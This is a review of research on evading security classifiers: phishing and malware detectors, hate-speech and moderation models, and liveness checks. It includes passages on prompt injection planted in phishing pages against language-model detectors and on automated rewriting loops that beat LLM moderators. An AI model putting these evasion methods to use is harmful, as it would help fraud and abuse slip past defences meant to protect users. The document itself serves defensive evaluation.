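A costly attack might get all 10,000 pages through. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an earlier attack that needed more than 24 hours of constant queries to a phishing detector running on the user's own device. Retraining the detector could undo that work. If each page that gets through earns $2 on average, the costly attack would gain a phisher with 10,000 pages $19,000, but one with 100 pages only $190. Small operators would therefore stick to cheap changes. The cost of an attack can fall sharply once somebody automates it and sells it to others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call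 "adversarial-malware as a service".

Attacks that take little effort can also have a large effect. In *Multi-SpacePhish* (2024), Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti tried another 24 easy changes to a page's code, sorted by whether a visitor would see no difference, a slight one or an obvious one. The most effective invisible change reduced one random forest's detection rate from 94.5% to 3.7%, and that of another, which used only the page's code, from 94.7% to zero. The most effective obvious change had little effect on most detectors.

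These are the best results from a long list of changes. A phisher who never sees the detector's verdicts wouldn't know which change to pick, and some combinations made pages easier to detect. The same invisible change worked unevenly on eight detectors from a phishing evasion contest. It cut two detectors' average confidence that a page was phishing from about 0.9 to 0.02, but very slightly raised the confidence of four others.

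Yuan and colleagues also tested attacks that were harder to carry out because they needed write access to two separate stages of the detector. These attacks mostly had little effect on the detectors the team had built. The most effective one lowered a neural network's detection rate from 86% to 64%, a much smaller drop than the best invisible change caused in the random forests.

### Why a random split flatters a malware detector

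All these attack results depend on how good the detector was before the attack, which malware researchers have often overestimated. Many split their data at random, as *FraudBench* did, so a detector could train on files newer than the ones in its test. This raises the detector's score because malware authors release many variants of one program. If a new family appears in October, a random split puts some of its variants in the training data and others in the test data. The detector then recognises the family easily, although a detector trained in September would never have seen it.

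Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested three published Android detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years and confirmed that earlier results were inflated. They blamed the dates of the apps and unrealistic proportions of malware. As with fraud, false alarms make up a larger share of a detector's flags when malware is rarer, so a test with too much malware makes the detector look more precise than it is. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even regularly retrained detectors may not perform consistently from one period to the next.

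Pierazzi and colleagues knew about this problem but still used a random split in their attack study. If they had tested on later apps, they could not have told whether an altered app evaded detection because of their alterations or because malware had changed since the detector was trained. A random split also gives the detector its best chance, making it harder to evade. That is sensible for measuring an attack, but the 90% detection rate before the attack is probably higher than the same detector would achieve on next year's malware.

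Splitting files by date requires reliable dates, and the compilation date stored in a Windows program can be false. Attackers falsify it to confuse investigators, and some honest developers' tools replace it with a fixed value. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared these dates with the dates on which about 2.9 million files first reached VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. The two dates often differed substantially, for harmless files as well as malicious ones. Raff and Kapoor also trained models to estimate when a file first appeared, but the estimates were too inaccurate to put files in order.

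Researchers therefore need outside records such as VirusTotal's, which not all of them can get. These records can also be late. Raff and Kapoor cite earlier work showing that an antivirus company may see a file 100 days before VirusTotal does, so some files in a "later" test set may be older than the newest training files.

### EMBER2024 and the files that antivirus products missed

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 3.2 million files, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs, that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The first 52 weeks of files are for training and the next 12 for testing, with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files each week. A standard classifier based on decision trees caught 94.48% of the malware in the test set while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. Joyce and colleagues note that detectors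 often have to keep the false alarm rate below 0.1%, so 1% is too high for many uses.

The dataset also has a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. At least 30 days later, five or more independent products recognised each of them as malware. The classifier did much worse on these files:

| Malicious files in the test | Share of all files in the test | Average precision | ROC AUC |
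|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set (303,000 files) | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| New malware families (2,709 files) | 0.9% | 0.899 | not reported |
| Challenge set (6,315 files) | 2% | 0.572 | 0.954 |

Average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) falls when malware is rarer, so that score isn't directly comparable between the first and last rows. But rarity can't explain most of the fall to 0.572, because malware was even rarer in the test on new families and the classifier still scored 0.899 there. ROC AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, doesn't depend on how rare malware is. By that measure, the classifier ranked 0.3% of pairs wrongly in the ordinary test and 4.6% with the challenge files, about 15 times as many.

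The programs' age doesn't explain the difference either. Raff and Kapoor found that only 605 of the 4,868 Windows programs in the challenge set first appeared after the training period. The classifier had trained on plenty of malware from the same months as the other programs.

The challenge set does not show how often attackers deliberately evade detection. A file may get past every antivirus product because its author tested it against them, or because it is new. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it on the later scan, and discarded unclear cases. Malware that stayed hidden for months would therefore count as harmless, so even the challenge set leaves out the most successful evaders.

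### What robustness costs on ordinary files

Adversarial training, which protected some of the fraud detectors, is also the usual defence against altered files. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports a test of it on a model that identifies file types, one component of a larger system. Before this training, the model correctly identified about 99% of ordinary files. Training against attacks that changed ten bytes of a file lowered this to 97%, and training against 15-byte attacks lowered it to less than 90%. Even the drop to 97% triples the mistakes, from about 10,000 to 30,000 per million files. The trained model resisted attacks that changed a few bytes, but attacks that changed more still succeeded.

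Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) proposes a cheaper defence that makes the features less precise, so that small changes matter less. It lowered accuracy on unaltered files by 0.4 points, to 91.0%. Attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time against this defence and 28.6% of the time against adversarial training, but the cheaper defence caught slightly more ordinary malware (93.0% versus 91.8%) and cost an estimated $401,000 less per year to run.

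The paper argues that the saving more than makes up for the extra successful attacks. Whether it does depends on how many attacks the defender faces and how much each successful one costs. If a successful attack costs $50,000, eight extra ones cancel the saving. At a difference of 5.8 percentage points, a defender would have eight extra successful attacks after about 140 attempts.

Robust training may help even when nobody attacks the model. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of Android malware, used an attacker that learns a general strategy instead of working out how to disguise each sample separately. Training on the varied samples it produced made detectors worse at first, but most of them then did slightly better than ordinary detectors as real malware changed. This suggests that some of the artificial samples resembled later malware. The detectors also resisted a kind of attack they had not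 trained on.

More varied training data does not always help, though. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on ordinary Windows files did much worse on files with heavily obfuscated (scrambled) code. Adding obfuscated files to the training data made the detectors worse on another large collection of malware.

### Attacking the whole antivirus system

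Commercial antivirus products rarely rely on one model. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer system for *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. The first layer checks a file for byte patterns from known malware, called signatures. The second is a model that examines the file without running it, and the third runs the file in an emulator and examines its behaviour. The researchers disguised 700 malicious programs by adding harmless content, and tested four levels of attacker knowledge about the first two layers.

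Signatures, the oldest of the three technologies, still stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them. Some of the content the attacker added matched a signature itself. When the attacker knew the signatures and avoided them, the figure fell to about 25%. Both figures may be too high, because Ponte and colleagues tested signatures collected in April 2025 on malware from 2022. Analysts could have written some of the signatures after seeing that same malware.

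The most robust version of the system sent every file that the second layer did not flag as malware to the emulator. This took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the alternatives. Faster versions let the second layer approve a file on its own when its confidence was high. The version that was quickest to train still caught about 96% of ordinary malware with about 1% false positives, so it would have looked excellent in a normal test. It was much weaker under attack, because a file that the second layer wrongly approved never reached the third. Its third layer had also trained on only 3,373 behaviour reports, compared with 67,611 in the most robust version, and stopped almost none of the attacks that did reach it.

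Even when a disguise fails, a file that gets past the first two layers can do some damage by using up time in the emulator. Ponte and colleagues did not try to fool the emulator or let their attacker learn from the whole system's verdicts, so a determined attacker might do better than theirs did.

### Language models as phishing detectors

A large language model can read an email or web page directly, without a fixed list of features. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such models can reach 95% accuracy, but are vulnerable to reworded emails and prompt injection. It covers three models that newer ones have since replaced. One of its experiments compared the same task in four languages, with these false positive rates:

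| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.0% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Bangla | 12.9% | 30.6% | 44.1% |
| Chinese | 14.1% | 17.1% | 44.7% |
| Hindi | 14.1% | 24.7% | 41.2% |

Each model caught at least as large a share of phishing emails in the other languages as in English, so changing the language did not help the emails get through. The models also flagged legitimate emails more often in the other languages, and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged nearly a third of those in Bangla.

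The test was very small. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, so the difference between catching 88.9% and 100% of the phishing emails was one email. A filter that approved every email in such a set would also be 95% accurate.

Prompt injection gives phishers a new way to evade detectors that use language models. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) placed instructions to the model in phishing pages, exploiting differences between what a language model reads and what a visitor sees. Even state-of-the-art models were vulnerable, both in controlled tests and on real phishing sites. The researchers also designed a defence that lowered the attack success rate across several models.

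These attacks meet Pierazzi's conditions more easily than altered programs do. The page still works, the visitor notices nothing, and the phisher doesn't need to know the model's features or weights. They are most likely to fail the preprocessing condition, because a defender can remove invisible text before the model reads the page. Hidden instructions to an AI could also count as evidence of phishing, since a real bank has little reason to put them on its login page.

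## Laboratory attacks on content moderation

Prompt injection can also target AI systems that review adverts, but most laboratory attacks on moderation use disguises, which hide a post's meaning from the model while people still understand it. Researchers test moderation models against disguises in three main ways:

- Functional tests check one ability at a time, such as telling an insult from a quotation of one. They show which abilities a model lacks.
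- Fixed sets of evasive text show whether a model recognises disguises that people have already used.
- Rewriting loops change a post after each refusal and submit it again. They show how well a model holds up against someone who keeps adapting.

### Testing one ability at a time

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of functional tests for models that detect hate speech. To find out where such models go wrong, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. The 29 tests contain 3,728 short English statements. Eighteen tests consist of hateful statements, and five of those tests use altered spelling. The other 11 consist of harmless statements that resemble hateful ones, such as posts that quote a hateful remark to condemn it.

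They ran the tests on two commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and on two copies of BERT, an early language model, each trained on a different collection of tweets. The table combines their results for individual tests.

| Model | Hateful statements caught, normal spelling | Hateful statements caught, altered spelling | Harmless statements wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
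| Perspective | 95% | 76% | 52% |
| BERT, first collection | 83% | 57% | 64% |
| BERT, second collection | 73% | 47% | 52% |
| SiftNinja | 7% | 13% | 13% |

Altered spelling lowered the detection rates of Perspective and the two BERT models by 19 to 27 percentage points. SiftNinja flagged few harmless statements only because it flagged very little overall. Perspective was the best at catching hate, but it also flagged 83% of the posts that condemned hate. The harmless statements were deliberately difficult, so we would expect much lower false positive rates on ordinary posts.

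The tested models date from around the end of 2020, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, with new spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. The test statements also never change, so they can't measure how well a model handles new slang.

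### What disguise does to a fixed set of posts

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) isolated the effect of disguise by giving language models the same Chinese text twice, once as written and once with visually altered characters. People who saw the altered characters on their own identified 99% of them correctly. The test used 980 texts and 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Disguise raised the models' average miss rate for harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points, or by 12.5 points when it covered the whole text.

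The models also misclassified about a quarter of the texts that they had classified correctly before disguise. Overall accuracy fell by only 5 points because disguise also turned some wrong answers into right ones. In a smaller, balanced subset, the models classified about 65% of the original texts correctly. If that rate holds for the whole set, disguise turned about 16% of all answers from right to wrong and about 11% from wrong to right. Much of the change may therefore come from inconsistent classification of difficult texts. People found the texts difficult too, and two annotators often disagreed about which of four categories a text belonged to.

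### Rewriting posts after each refusal

*EvoHarmBench*, the Chinese moderation test, was published in August 2026 and combines a fixed set with a rewriting loop. Its 5,002 user-reported posts come from shopping, social-media and local-services platforms, with about 1,000 in each of five categories: adverts that lure customers off the platform, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam.

Jian and colleagues sorted the posts into 229 clusters of between 5 and 25, each with similar meanings and disguises. The loop looks for one strategy that works for a whole cluster, since a spammer would want a method to reuse. Each round has four steps:

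1. A language model rewrites every post in the cluster according to the current strategy.
2. The moderation model decides whether to block each version and gives its reasons.
3. A judging model compares each version with the original and scores how recognisable the harmful meaning still is.
4. Another model reads the results and proposes a new strategy, which the loop keeps only if it raises the cluster's score.

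DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese language model, performed every task except moderation. The table compares the success rate after twelve rounds with the share of original posts that each large model missed. The success rate counts only rewrites that got past moderation and stayed recognisably harmful.

| Moderation model | Missed without rewriting | Success after twelve rounds | Abuse only, after twelve rounds | Pornography only, after twelve rounds |
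|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% | 94.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% | 93.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% | 96.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% | 98.5% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% | 91.7% |

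Against six small models (three originals and a further-trained version of each), the average was 91.2%. Abuse was the hardest category to get past the large models. Pornography was the easiest, and gambling and fraud were nearly as easy, at 89.8%, possibly because an insult loses its force if the victim has to decode it, whereas someone looking for a gambling site will make the effort.

A fixed test on these posts would have found an average failure rate of 38.4% for the large models, less than half the rate after rewriting. Even the lower figure doesn't apply to harmful posts in general, because every post in the set had already got past a platform's moderation. Before rewriting, the large models caught an average of 62% of these posts that the platforms had missed.

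The 42-point increase came from both using a language model to rewrite the posts and letting it learn from refusals, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so an attacker would gain little from continuing much longer.

### What the 80% figure depends on

The result depends heavily on the model that does the rewriting. Jian and colleagues repeated the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro, replacing DeepSeek with two other models. Success fell from 73.0% to 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and to 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which mostly refused to help or produced harmless text. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the posts without any rewriting, so twelve rounds with Qwen added little. However, the replacement models also judged the results, and stricter judging could account for some of the drop.

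The loop also gets far more feedback than most posters do. Twelve rounds on a cluster of 25 posts comes to about 300 submissions. Each one gets a written explanation of the verdict, and nobody bans the account. Some platforms do give quick feedback. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes a filter on the gaming platform that often masks only part of a message, and reports that users changed their language to get past it. But a bulk spammer would probably lose many accounts in 300 attempts.

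An attacker could instead practise on a different model. Jian and colleagues tested this by submitting finished rewrites that the loop had developed against one of three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to the other two. Between 49% and 55% got through, which is 14 to 21 percentage points more than those models missed without rewriting. When the loop could learn from the target, the gain was 36 to 41 points. So a poster with no feedback from the platform could still get roughly 40–50% of the benefit.

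Readability is harder to assess. People checked 438 rewrites that had got past a moderator. When the judging model labelled a rewrite recognisably harmful, people agreed 83.8% of the time. This is barely better than assuming every rewrite was harmful, which would have been right 81.3% of the time.

The numbers don't support Jian and colleagues' claim that their success rates are a conservative lower bound. They base it on the judging model also having rejected many rewrites that people could still recognise as harmful. If 83.8% of the successes were genuine, the large models' average would fall from 80.3% to about 67%. Adding back the wrongly rejected rewrites could raise it to about 82% at most, and only if the moderators had let through every one of them.

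The judging model also received the original post alongside each rewrite, whereas readers on the platform would see only the rewrite. Some of the rewrites counted as successes may therefore be unreadable to their intended audience.

The moderators had instructions to let a post through if the evidence was insufficient, both with and without rewriting, so leniency alone can't explain the increase. Stricter instructions might have lowered both figures, but they would also have blocked more innocent posts. The test doesn't penalize that, so a model that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

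Jian and colleagues expect the same weakness in other languages but tested only Chinese, which has unusually many characters that look or sound alike. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since the test, and no *EvoHarmBench* results for them seem to have appeared.

### Why training on past posts helped little

The further-trained versions of the small models were trained on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful. After twelve rounds, the attack succeeded against 92.2% of posts for the original Qwen3-4B and 89.1% for the further-trained version. The rate rose from 91.2% to 91.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

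Jian and colleagues explain that this training teaches a model to reject familiar ways of breaking the rules, whereas the loop keeps changing the wording until something unfamiliar works. For example, a filter that has learned a hundred coded words for gambling can still miss a new one. The training may also have been less useful because each post was labeled only yes or no, so the model never saw a coded expression next to its plain meaning.

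The test also makes improvement hard to see. Nearly every attack succeeds by the twelfth round, so a model that took ten attempts to defeat instead of two would score about the same, even though the difference would matter a lot to a spammer who loses an account with each refusal. Training clearly helped in one category, pornography, where the attack success rate against Qwen3-4B fell from 98.6% to 79.0%.

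Jian and colleagues did not train any model on the loop's rewrites. Doing so would be equivalent to the adversarial training that protected Taobao's fraud detector, though the loop could then search for new rewrites that evade the retrained model.

### Switching off the weak parts of a classifier

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tried to find the parts of a toxicity classifier that an attack exploits, whereas training changes the whole model at once. They trained separate versions of BERT and a later variant, RoBERTa, on Jigsaw, a set of comments written by people, and on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups.

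One paper's white-box attack replaces words with similar ones until the classifier changes its answer. It worked on 33% to 69% of texts, depending on the model and dataset. The paper's claim that attacks reduce accuracy to nearly zero is misleading, because it refers only to texts on which the attack succeeded.

BERT and RoBERTa each contain 144 attention heads, small components that combine information from different words. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off one head at a time and checked whether the classifier then labelled the attacked texts correctly. On Jigsaw, switching off a single head corrected about 50% of the successfully attacked texts with BERT and 70% with RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, switching off the best single head corrected about 24% with either model. The results held on texts not used to choose the heads. In Llama Guard 2, a much larger moderation model from Meta, switching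 off one of 1,024 heads corrected 37% on ToxiGen, but the researchers did not measure how this affected ordinary accuracy.

The Jigsaw result is less useful for stopping evasion than it looks. Only 7.9% of the attacked comments were toxic, so most of the successful attacks had made a non-toxic comment look toxic. The crucial head helps the classifier recognise toxicity, so switching it off corrects these mistakes by making the classifier less likely to label a comment toxic.

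In Furniturewala and Zubiaga's own follow-up test, 90% of the texts were toxic. Switching off the two most vulnerable heads corrected only 7% of attacked texts with BERT and 10% with RoBERTa, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell by 19 and 37 points. A platform that used this defence would let through many more toxic comments. The ToxiGen models did better in the same test, gaining 16 and 38 points on attacked texts with little change on unaltered ones.

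The benefit also differed between minority groups, which Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret as unequal vulnerability to attack. On ToxiGen, switching off two heads corrected more than 40% of attacked texts about Native Americans but only about 10% of those about Chinese people in the worst case. On Jigsaw, the share corrected for BERT ranged from about 50% for comments about Black people to 100% for those about people with learning disabilities. These figures measure how well the repair worked, not how often attacks succeeded against each group. Several of the Jigsaw groups, including the one at 100%, had fewer than 30 attacked texts.

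Röttger and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing models, without an attack, on statements that were identical except for the group they named. One of their BERT models correctly classified 35% of the statements about women, compared with 69–74% for each of the other six groups. Perspective correctly classified about 80% for each of the seven groups, so these gaps are avoidable.

### Innocent posts caught by stricter filters

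The simplest defence against disguised words is to block the disguises as well. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) estimated the burden this would place on a Chinese social network. The researchers wanted to help people evade political censorship, so they replaced the forbidden words in 608 censored posts with others that sounded alike. The new versions stayed up three times as long, although the site eventually removed them at the same rate. Most readers understood 99% of them.

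Blocking every sound-alike of the site's forbidden words would have wrongly stopped about 20 million posts a day, or 20% of all posts. Having people check the matches instead would have taken an estimated 15 extra hours of work a day for each forbidden word.

A filter can also detect disguised words without a list of them, by looking for words used in unusual ways. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025), a study of drug slang, found that one such detector mistook many innocent misspellings for slang because it gave rare words high scores, and misspellings are usually rare.

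Making a filter stricter overall may achieve even less. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the automatic chat filter of the streaming site Twitch, in channels that only they could see. They used sensitive phrases in harmless sentences, for example to educate people about discrimination. A moderate setting blocked 89.5% of these sentences and the strictest blocked 98.5%. But stricter settings caught only about 1% more hate, and even the strictest caught just 22% of the hateful messages in the main test. Some small changes to hateful phrases cut detection from 100% to 4%, so the stricter setting in this test hardly affected anyone willing to change a few characters.

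Language models have a milder form of the same problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, visual disguise raised the share of harmless or unclear texts that the models flagged by 4.7 points. The increase was about the same when only words irrelevant to whether the text was harmful were disguised. When the models were warned about disguises and told that a disguise is not itself a violation, they kept only 1 to 1.5 points more of their correct answers. Wang and colleagues advise platforms not to block text just because it looks unusual, since dialect and playful typography can too.

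Training against attacks can also hurt innocent users. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga added attacked comments to RoBERTa's Jigsaw training data, the model classified 59% of attacked comments correctly, up from none, but its accuracy on ordinary comments fell from 94.5% to 83.6%. Only 7.9% of the test comments were toxic, so even if the retrained model missed all of them, it must have wrongly flagged at least 9% of innocent comments, compared with at most 6% before.

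On ToxiGen, the same method improved resistance to attack without reducing ordinary accuracy. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports a similar result with training data that pairs toxic sentences with neutral ones and includes disguised versions of both. Disguise alone doesn't indicate toxicity in this data, because half of the disguised examples are neutral. Models trained on it got better at recognising disguised toxic text and did as well as before on plain text.

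## Contests, red-team exercises and certification tests

In most of the laboratory attacks described so far, a program searched for disguises. In contests and similar tests, people choose their own methods, but the rules set the goal, the access they get and what earns a reward.

| Test | Who attacks | Who picks the methods | What the attackers earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open contest | Anyone who enters | The contestants | A prize for the best score under published rules |
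| Commissioned red team | Specialists whom the system's owner hires | The team, within agreed limits | A fee, whatever they find |
| Bug bounty | Any outsider, at any time | The outsider, within published limits | A payment for each new flaw they report |
| Certification test | Laboratory staff | The laboratory, from its own catalogue | A fee, usually whether the product passes or fails |

Apruzzese and colleagues note that red teams testing machine-learning systems often exploit security gaps unrelated to the model. Such a break-in matters to the system's owner, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could evade the classifier.

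A bug bounty gives a rough idea of what an attack costs. If someone reports a flaw for $500, they probably put less than $500 worth of work into finding it. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, because the people able to find the flaw may earn more by exploiting it.

### The 2021 phishing contest

Security companies and researchers have run open contests in evading detectors. In one that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants received ten phishing pages in August 2021 and had 42 days to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could submit any page and see each detector's estimate of the probability that it was phishing. Contestants scored a point for each detector that gave a page an estimate below 0.1, so the maximum was 70. Ties went to the contestant who had used the fewest queries, with each detector's check of a page counted as one query.

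Four teams got perfect scores:

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (two people) | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd (one person) | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winning pair's attack used the fewest queries, about half as many as the lone contestant's, but query counts don't measure all the effort involved. The lone contestant finished a month earlier. If every day up to the last submission is counted as a day of work, the lone contestant spent 12 person-days and the pair spent 84, seven times as many (Apruzzese and colleagues say eight). The true figures could be much lower, since the organisers recorded submissions and not hours of work.

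If those figures are right, the pair spent 72 extra days of work to save 288 queries, or $50 per query saved at $200 a day. That might be worthwhile for a spammer who loses an account with each failed attempt, but a malware author testing in private would probably prefer the fourth team's approach, which used automation and seems to have needed little human effort.

The scoring rule also changed what teams did. A public leaderboard showed each team's evasions and query count, so from day 12 the other teams knew they had to use fewer than 608 queries. The winners said they first considered training a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw the leader had needed only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account because the winners made their first submission ten days before the 343 appeared, and submitted nine pages that evaded every detector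 only seven hours after it did.

The rules rewarded spending weeks finding ways to use fewer queries, whatever the winners' reasons for doing so. If the prize had gone to the first perfect score, the lone contestant would have won by four weeks, and the other teams would probably have used more automation.

### The 2020 malware contest

The previous year's contest in the same series had a round for defenders and then one for attackers. Defenders submitted malware detectors that had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, flag at most 1% of harmless files and return a result within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious Windows programs to disguise without breaking them. They could submit files to the detectors and see the scores.

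The winning defenders combined signatures, a model that examined files without running them, and a layer to deal with attackers who learned from repeated queries. Their system stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted in the attack round.

The winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector, including that one. They had noticed that the models mostly failed to recognise malware hidden inside another program, and they described their techniques as known and simple. A buyer who saw only the 77% figure would not have known that one team had beaten the detector every time.

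Both contests were easier than crime in some respects, because contestants saw exact scores, nobody blocked them, and they had to succeed only once with each page or program. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a 2022 discussion reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues that the main expense is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious trait in common, rather than finding a disguise. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. He has a commercial interest in that prediction because Sophos sells the defence, but neither contest measured the expense he describes.

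### Fake faces and false video

Many banks let people open an account from home by photographing an identity document and then their own face. One model checks the document, another compares the face on it with the new photo, and a liveness detector checks whether a real person is in front of the camera. Active detectors require the person to do something, such as turn their head, while passive ones only analyse the image.

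In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. In a camera injection, the attacker feeds false video into the software in place of the camera's picture. A detector that spots the edge of a mask well may miss injected video.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing liveness detectors, covers only attacks in front of the camera. It defines two main error rates:

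*APCER = fakes of one type accepted as real / all fakes of that type presented*

*BPCER = real people classed as fakes / all real people presented*

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is a false negative rate, the share of fakes that a system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is a false positive rate, the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as fake. APCER is calculated separately for each type of fake because an average can hide a serious weakness. ISO/IEC gives the example of two systems that each face ten types of fake. System A stops every fake of nine types but none of the tenth, so it stops 90% overall. System B stops 85% of each type. System A has the better average, but anyone who discovers the tenth type can defeat it every time.

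### What a laboratory pass means

ISO/IEC does not set a pass mark. Laboratories and industry bodies set their own, so a company that calls its product "ISO certified" is wrong, as iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) explains. iBeta is an American test laboratory whose levels many vendors quote. In 2022 its rules for testing liveness alone were:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fakes | Photographs, paper masks, videos on a screen | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation |
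| Materials for each type | Up to $30 | Up to $300 |
| Types of fake | 6 | 5 |
| Total attempts | 900 | 750 |
| Successful attacks allowed | 0% | 1% |

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, allowed fakes a success rate of up to 15% at its first level and 7% at its second. Its test also requires the fake to match the victim's face, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with iBeta's. Two products with a "Level 2" pass may have met very different requirements.

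iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) reports a pass in which none of 750 attempts succeeded. The testers made 150 attempts with each of five types of fake, with a limit of 24 hours per type. If the attempts were independent, 150 failures with a given type would rule out a success rate above about 2%, with 95% confidence. An attacker whose fake worked 2% of the time would have a 64% chance of getting in at least once in 50 attempts, if the bank allowed that many.

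The attempts weren't fully independent either. Showing the same mask 150 times provides less information than showing 150 different masks once each.

A company can also pass a certification test after first failing it. According to *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article in Biometric Update, companies may retry twice after failing iBeta's preliminary review and once after failing the test itself. Retries are reasonable if the aim is to improve products, but a company that retries already knows something about the attacks that beat its product.

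iBeta has since added a third level with custom-made, highly realistic masks and looser limits on time and money. By early 2026 one company, Yoti, had passed it, while several others were still trying, as Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness* reports.

### Government tests of identity checks

The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 liveness detectors in 2025, and the results came out in March 2026. The test used 645 volunteers, several models of phone and three classes of attack, from printed photographs to attacks with specialised equipment. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems and one of the 12 passive systems met the department's threshold for stopping attacks. Two of the 18 met all the thresholds, which also covered speed and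 errors on real people.

The best passive system, from the company Paravision, accepted 1.7% of fakes and rejected about 0.5% of real people. One active system accepted no fakes but rejected about 6% of real people, slightly over the limit.

Vendors described their results selectively. Incode announced that it had the second-lowest attack error rate among the passive systems and had met the thresholds for real users and speed. It did not mention the threshold for attacks, which it must have missed because Paravision's was the only passive system to meet it. Paravision (2026) reports that the next-best passive system's error rate was eight times its own, or about 14%.

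More expensive fakes weren't always harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports Aware's claim that its passive system stopped every attack in the most sophisticated class. But the system missed the overall threshold, so some simpler fakes must have got through. A laboratory can't assume that a product that passes a difficult test would also pass an easier one.

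Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes an earlier round in which four of 21 systems stopped every attack, while the worst accepted 88% of printed photographs and videos shown on a screen. Active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. Making such a system stricter would probably harm older customers the most.

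Document checks did even worse than liveness detectors. Only two of the seven systems in the 2025 test met the threshold for detecting fake documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected more than 97% of real documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes. A good liveness detector can't make up for a weak document check when a fraudster shows their own face and a forged document with their own photograph.

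### Do laboratory results fail in the field?

Vendors often claim that passing a laboratory test is weak evidence of how a product performs in real use. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* compares iBeta's test to a safety mark on an appliance, which shows that a product meets a minimum standard but not which product is best. Paravision also points out that iBeta's public results show only that a product passed, and that a product can often pass while rejecting up to 15% of real people. Paravision did very well in the government's RIVR test, so it has an interest in persuading buyers to rely on it.

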